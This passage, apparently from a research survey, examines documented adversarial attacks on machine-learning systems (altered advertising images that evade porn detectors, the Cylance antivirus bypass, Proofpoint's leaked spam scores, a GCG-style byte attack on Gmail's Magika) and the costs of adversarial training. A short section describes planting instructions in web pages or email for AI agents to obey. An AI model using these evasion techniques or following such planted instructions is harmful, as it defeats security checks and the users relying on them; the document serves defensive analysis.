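The third step works because the advertiser has to leave something recognisable for customers. Malèna reported 4,353 images, or about one in 930.

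| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covered parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotated it | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurred it | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed its colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added a texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Made it semi-transparent or overlaid it | 46 | 1.0% |

The best of the four detectors, an open model from Yahoo, caught 39.7% of the altered images, and Google's service caught about 30%. More than a third of the images (35.6%) escaped all four. These figures understate the detectors' performance, because the sample excluded any picture that all four caught. But when Yuan and colleagues applied five of the techniques to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, Google's and Yahoo's detectors did worse, so the alterations cause at least some of the failures.

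The count of 4,353 is less certain than it looks. In a test on 500 images, half of them altered advertisements, 91% of Malèna's reports were correct, but it wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images. At that rate, four million ordinary images would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Either the test images were unusually difficult or the team checked the results further. The paper calls more than 4,000 of the images "confirmed" but does not explain how.

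These advertisers do not work under a perturbation budget like those set in laboratory studies. Their customers only need to recognise the subject and read the contact details, which they can do despite visible noise. Optimisation is most useful when the change has to stay small, so they have little reason to use it.

Yuan and colleagues also searched for pictures with nearly invisible changes that got past all the detectors, and found none. To check whether Malèna would have missed such pictures, they used a strong gradient attack against Yahoo's model to make 200 optimised examples. Yahoo's model missed all of them, but Malèna caught 196. If each of the 4,353 images had a one-in-1,000 chance of being of this kind, the chance of finding none would have been about 1%.

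That is better evidence than the phishing logs provide, but the search could have missed pictures optimised against Baidu's filter. An advertiser on Baidu's forum has to fool only that filter, and a picture that does so might not transfer to Google's, Yahoo's and Clarifai's detectors.

The pictures also show how easily an attacker can vary an image. One campaign posted 1,325 images through 1,314 accounts over three months to promote at least seven sex apps, and 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture. This is a crude version of the attack-building tool that Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, described.

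Advertisers whose images got past a filter could still lose their accounts. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts involved on its forum. On Weibo, 399 of 472 were still active.

In a small check on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six altered advertisements in 80,000 images, about a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers a reason to disguise their pictures.

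### Attacks on security products

Researchers carried out the best-known attack on a machine learning security product. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, published a detailed description of a way around it in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (July 2019).

The researchers installed the product and turned on its detailed logs, which recorded a score for each file from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). They then took the software apart, extracted the model and called the product's own scoring function, so they could test any number of files. Many of the model's 7,000 input values depended on text inside a file. The product had a list of exceptions for certain programs, including a popular video game. When the researchers added text from the game to the end of malicious files, the score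 of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999.

Skylight Cyber's researchers could have computed gradients for a white-box attack, since the network consisted of three tables of weights with simple functions between them. They looked for a shortcut instead. Raff and colleagues point out that the resulting attack resembles a 2005 method in which spammers add "good" words to an email to get it past a filter.

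Skylight Cyber reported bypassing Cylance's antivirus with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, reports a success rate of about 85%, and 50% according to Cylance's own tests. It describes the effort as low in either case, because an attacker only has to add text to a file, not rewrite the program.

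Criminals had a chance to copy the attack. Skylight Cyber did not inform Cylance before publishing, according to Loeb (2019) in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance issued a patch three days later, and SecurityWeek reports that the company played down the impact. Skylight Cyber withheld the name of the game until September, when it said the home edition was still vulnerable, although Cylance had by then told the CERT Coordination Center it had fully fixed the problem.

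The warning mentions no criminal use, but it was published only two weeks after the attack became public, so criminals could have used the attack later. According to the warning, attackers would still be able to use the remaining input values for similar tricks.

The attack on Proofpoint, an email security company, relied on spam scores that the company's software leaked in email headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a surrogate on them and used it to find wording that the filter would rate favourably. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that they used what they learned to bypass the live system.

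Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. The company says the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that a separate engine handled viruses and malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. It rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company has an interest in a low rating, but frequent updates are a real obstacle for attackers, because a surrogate trained on old scores becomes less useful as the filter changes. Neither account reports any harm to customers.

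### Exercises and crimes

Catalogues of attacks often list tests alongside crimes. The *Case Studies Page* of one early catalogue describes its cases as "real world attacks on production ML systems", but the attackers it lists are average users, researchers and red teams (testers who imitate attackers). "Real world" refers to the systems attacked. The AI Incident Database also includes Skylight Cyber's own article as a report, so even the few results that a search there returns may include demonstrations.

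MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, still updated) catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and grades each as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. PromptRiskDB, a site that summarises ATLAS case studies, labels *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *ProofPoint Evasion* as exercises. A red team carried out a third case on the site, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*.

| Case | Attacker | Access | Reported harm |
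|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Researchers at Skylight Cyber | The whole model, extracted from the product | None |
| Proofpoint | Researchers at Silent Break Security | Scores in email headers | None |
| Microsoft Azure | A red team | The target model, data and an exposed interface | None |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | Stolen photographs and a face recognition check | $77 million |

The Azure case is the clearest example of optimising inputs to attack a working service. The red team had the kind of access that an outsider would first have to steal. It used the target model to build adversarial examples offline, tested them through the exposed interface and then used them successfully on the live system.

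The tax fraud is the only clear crime for profit among the eight supposedly real-world cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed. The criminals used photographs of other people to make deepfakes, artificial videos that responded as a live person would. They then passed the face recognition check under stolen identities and issued fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues do not describe any optimisation against the face recogniser. The recogniser may even have matched the faces correctly, in which case the mistake was to accept a matching face as proof that the person was there.

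### Instructions planted for AI systems

Another simple method is to plant an instruction in a web page or email and hope that an AI agent reading it will obey, as in OpenAI's demonstration with the resignation email. The instruction can be an ordinary sentence, so the attacker needs no gradient or surrogate model. The same sentence may work on several products because they are all built to follow written requests. An optimised suffix like GCG's is usually a string that no person would write, and it often fails to transfer to other models.

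The two methods can overlap, as in the automated attacks by OpenAI and by Nasr and colleagues. A planted instruction is therefore an optimised attack only if its author tested and refined it against a model, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished text whether that happened.

Planted instructions should be easier to count than optimised images, because anyone who collects web pages can search them for commands addressed to AI systems. But such a count measures attempts rather than harm, which occurs only if an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and has permission to do something damaging. Some of the instructions will also come from researchers or pranksters, so these counts, like the older catalogues, need to separate tests from crimes.

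### Cheaper means or unnoticed attacks?

Few real attacks with adversarial examples have been documented, perhaps because attackers have easier methods. Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. Raff and colleagues give the example of packers, widely available programs that disguise malicious software so that antivirus products fail to recognise it.

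Computation costs too little to explain why attackers prefer simple methods such as blurring a logo. But unlike blurring a logo, an optimised attack also requires a tool that someone has to build, and either a suitable surrogate model or many queries to the target.

The other explanation is that optimised attacks happen but nobody recognises them. The phishing logs do not rule this out, and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

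For phishing and illegal advertising, the first explanation has better support. Researchers found many simple alterations and showed that they worked, while the case for hidden optimised attacks rests on gaps in the data. Some attackers may still use gradients, particularly when a picture has to get past a human moderator as well as a filter, because a moderator would notice visible noise but might miss a small optimised change.

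Adversarial examples may also have become more practical for attackers since these studies. The advertising images date from 2018 and the phishing pages from 2022, before coding agents could write and improve attack programs for a few dollars. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company strengthens only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

They recommend that companies take a random sample of a model's decisions and have people label them carefully. The sample would include the confident mistakes missing from the phishing logs, which would help a company estimate how many attacks succeed. The company still could not tell which of those attacks had used a gradient.

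## When is adversarial training worth its price?

Adversarial training is worthwhile when the attacks it stops would do more damage than the ordinary mistakes it adds. In practice, this requires attacks that are either frequent or far more damaging than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues express this in a simple cost model and conclude that most companies should not build robust models at present.

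### The break-even point

The model has five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the normal model.
- z is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the normal model. They also assume that attacks have no effect on the robust model, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The expected cost per input is then

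normal model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A) + c_a · p

robust model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A + z) + c_a · p · (1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the shared terms gives

c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the saving from the attacks the robust model stops, and the right side is the cost of its extra ordinary errors. The robust model is worthwhile if the left side is larger. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition simplifies to z = A · p.

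In Raff and colleagues' example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Few robust image classifiers come that close to a normal one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. Where published figures existed for the same network, the average loss in accuracy was between 4 and 14 points across the four benchmarks. Bunzel did not retrain the normal models, and the ImageNet figures came from older training recipes, so the loss there may be larger.

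Suppose z is 10 points and the other figures stay the same. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks. The normal model makes 495 ordinary errors and gets all 100 attacked inputs wrong, while the robust model makes 1,485 ordinary errors and gets 15 attacked inputs wrong. The company accepts 990 extra ordinary errors to prevent 85 adversarial ones, which is worthwhile only if an adversarial error costs more than about 11.6 times as much as an ordinary one. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, that threshold rises to about 118 times.

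Such ratios are possible. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court may order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

### Adding the cost of training

Raff and colleagues next add D, the extra cost of training the robust model. Both the 2023 and 2025 versions of the paper print the cost of the robust model as

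D + (1 − A + z) · [c_n · (1 − p) − c_a · p]

The minus sign must be a mistake, because it would turn errors on attacked inputs into savings. With a plus sign, and the same cost c for both kinds of error, the break-even point is

c = D / (A · p − z)

which is the result the paper itself gives. Another statement in the paper does not fit the formula. Raff and colleagues write that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the normal model is least accurate, but for a fixed z the benefit, A · p − z, grows with accuracy.

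D must be a cost per input, like the other terms, so a company can divide the cost of training by the number of inputs the model will process. For the ResNet-50 that Gupta and colleagues trained, the extra computing cost was about $18. If z were 0.5 points, the robust model would avoid 4,500 errors over a million inputs, and the $18 would pay off if each error cost more than 0.4 cents. Adding $20,000 of expert labour would raise the break-even cost per error to about $4.45. But if z is larger than A · p and both kinds of error cost the same, adversarial training loses money even if the computing is free.

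### When some attacks fail and others succeed

Real attacks sometimes fail against normal models and often succeed against robust ones. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, therefore use the accuracy of both models under attack. If g is the robust model's accuracy under attack minus the normal model's, the break-even condition becomes

c_a · p · g = c_n · (1 − p) · z

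Raff and colleagues' version is the special case g = A − z. With equal error costs, the condition gives Samsinger and colleagues' rule, which is not to defend a classifier if the share of attacked inputs is at most

z / (z + g)

This threshold is about 17% for one of Mądry and colleagues' networks, where adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. It is about 10% for networks trained with the "free" method. The version that reuses each batch twice is the best choice between 10% and 30%, and the more robust version, which reuses each batch eight times, is worthwhile only above 30%.

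For each of Bunzel's benchmarks, the table uses the same formulas to compare the most robust model with the best normal model of any design. The comparison assumes that the normal model fails on every attacked input.

| Benchmark and limit on the change | Normal model | Robust model, ordinary inputs | Robust model, under attack | Attacked share needed if errors cost the same | Cost ratio needed if 1% of inputs are attacks |
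|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.4% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.3% | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.4% | 19 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 31.9% | 46 |

The robust models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best normal models may cost more to run.

Adversarial training is even harder to justify if the normal model already resists many attacks, for example because attackers have to rely on transfer. Suppose the normal model gets 40% of attacked inputs right and the robust one 60%. If z is 10 points and 1% of inputs are attacked, an adversarial error would have to be about 50 times as harmful as an ordinary one for adversarial training to be worthwhile.

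### Which attacks are realistic?

Raff and colleagues sort attacks into a grid to estimate p for different situations. The grid covers adversarial examples, which they call evasion; poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data; and inversion, in which the attacker extracts the training data or copies the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
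| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A cell is "solvable" if other techniques can largely remove the risk, and "impractical" if an attack is unlikely because the attacker would need so much information. For evasion, p is low for black-box attacks, medium for gray-box attacks and about zero for white-box attacks. Only the two "realistic" cells in the grid justify a robust model.

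Raff and colleagues say they based these values on the scenarios and their own judgement. The grid contains no measured attack rates, and "low" could mean 1% or 0.001%, a difference that would change the required cost ratio a thousandfold. The 2025 version adds that the grid describes an average company and that an "impractical" attack may be a real concern for a particular company.

Gmail was such an exception. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a model Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and choose the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights Gmail used, so a white-box attack required no stolen information. The team adapted GCG to change bytes inside a file, and changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. A misidentified file goes to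 a scanner built for another file type, and the team showed, with Gmail's permission, that such files could get past the whole system.

Google has since deployed a hardened version. If Google keeps certain details secret, even an attacker with ample resources needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The original attack is also a counterexample to the general argument that an attacker with white-box access has an easier way in, because the usual alternative, disguising the malware itself, takes a lot of work.

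### Eight cases and their remedies

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and proposed a remedy for each.

| Case | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool Cylance | A robust model |
| Data and code exposed by a face recognition company | A robust model, plus offline storage of the original data and answers limited to "match" or "no match" |
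| Proofpoint's spam filter copied from leaked scores | None, because other parts of the system still worked |
| Deepfakes used to defraud a Chinese tax office | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| A printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | A changing match threshold, cropping, or a person who removes the patch from the picture |
| Added sound to pass as another speaker | Access only from registered devices |
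| A translation service copied through queries | None, because copying all its language pairs would take over 5,000 such attacks |
| Bing accused of copying Google's search results | None |

They recommend a robust model in only two of the eight cases, both of which exposed a product's inner workings to outsiders.

The review is weak evidence about how often companies need robust models. Raff and colleagues left out catalogue entries that lacked a second detailed source or relied on human effort alone, and added well-known research papers. Several of the eight cases involve no adversarial example. Raff and colleagues also chose the remedies afterwards and did not test them against an attacker who adapts. For instance, a patch on a hat is easy to crop out, but an attacker who expects cropping might use make-up instead.

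### Cheaper measures

For adversarial examples, Raff and colleagues prefer measures that reduce p or make a successful attack less useful:

- **Restricted access.** A company can require a credit card or an access key before anyone may use the model.
- **Second checks.** Hand-written rules or another form of identification can catch what the model misses.
- **Retraining.** An attack may stop working when the model changes. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter but call this a slow method.
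- **Audits.** Besides labelling a random sample of decisions, staff can look into unusual customers, such as someone in France who queries a translation service in many languages but never in French.

These measures have drawbacks too, but they may add fewer errors than a robust model. If a second check stops 50 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example and wrongly holds up 100 ordinary users, it causes two needless delays per attack stopped, compared with 11.6 extra errors for the robust model. A needless delay may also do less harm than a wrong decision.

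The break-even formula needs p, the share of decisions that involve an attack, and an audit puts an upper limit on it. If a random sample of 3,000 decisions contains no attacks, p is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. With 300 decisions, the limit rises to 1%. This assumes that the labellers recognise every attack and that attackers do not change their behaviour after the audit.

The other measures work better for some products than for others. A bank can check identities, but a free chatbot or email service has to accept inputs from almost anyone. Quarterly retraining does little against an attack that takes minutes to build. If the model's weights are public, as Magika's are, an attacker can start building a new attack as soon as a new version is released.

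### Cheap attacks and persistent attackers

The share of attacked inputs also depends on whether attacks are profitable. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attack pays if its success rate exceeds

(O + F) / (R + F)

where O is the cost of making one adversarial example, R the reward for a success and F the penalty for a failure. If an attempt costs one cent, a success brings $10 and failures have no penalty, a success rate above 0.1% is enough. A rational attacker would then attack every input they control. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that this could be as little as 1% of all inputs, in which case a company might still do better with the normal model.

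The formula leaves out the cost of building the attack tool, because Samsinger and colleagues assume the attacker has already paid it. If the tool is expensive to build, p can stay low even when each attempt is cheap. The attack-writing agents tested in *Claudini* and by Carlini and colleagues lower that building cost, so past attack rates may underestimate future ones.

The break-even formula treats each attempt as a separate possible loss, but an attacker who wants one forbidden answer or one fraudulent payment can keep trying. If a robust model stops 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to protect products that are open to everyone, and to avoid relying on adversarial training alone.

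Robustness and penalties work better together. Suppose each failed attempt costs the attacker an account worth $5. With the earlier reward and cost, an attack is then profitable only if it succeeds more than about 33% of the time. It is still profitable against a normal model, which it always fools, but not against the robust model, which it fools 20% of the time. Without the penalty, attacking the robust model would be profitable too.

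A company can also train against attackers who want to make a profit. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces the usual perturbation budget with the money an attacker would spend or the profit they would make. This suits loan applications and similar records, where faking one entry may cost much more than faking another.

### Where Raff and colleagues recommend robust models

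Raff and colleagues recommend robust models where attackers have a lot to gain or a lot of resources. They name governments, which other states may attack, as well as banks and successful companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model, then make the models at highest risk more robust and change the surrounding processes to reduce the remaining risk, and they advise other companies to at least include robustness in their long-term plans. Hospitals seem less urgent to them, because criminals currently earn more from ransomware there.

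For banks, the loss of accuracy may sometimes be small. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) measured how often a credit model ranks a risky account above a safe one. Adversarial training raised this from 73.5% to 74.3% on ordinary data and from 65.8% to 66.6% under a PGD attack. When no accuracy is lost, z is zero or less, and the training cost is the only drawback of the robust model. But the protection was also slight, since the gain under attack was less than one point, about a tenth of the drop the attack had caused.

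Raff and colleagues say that knowledge of the particular problem can make a defence stronger and cheaper. They cite one such defence in computer vision that worked for several years, and another for malware detection.
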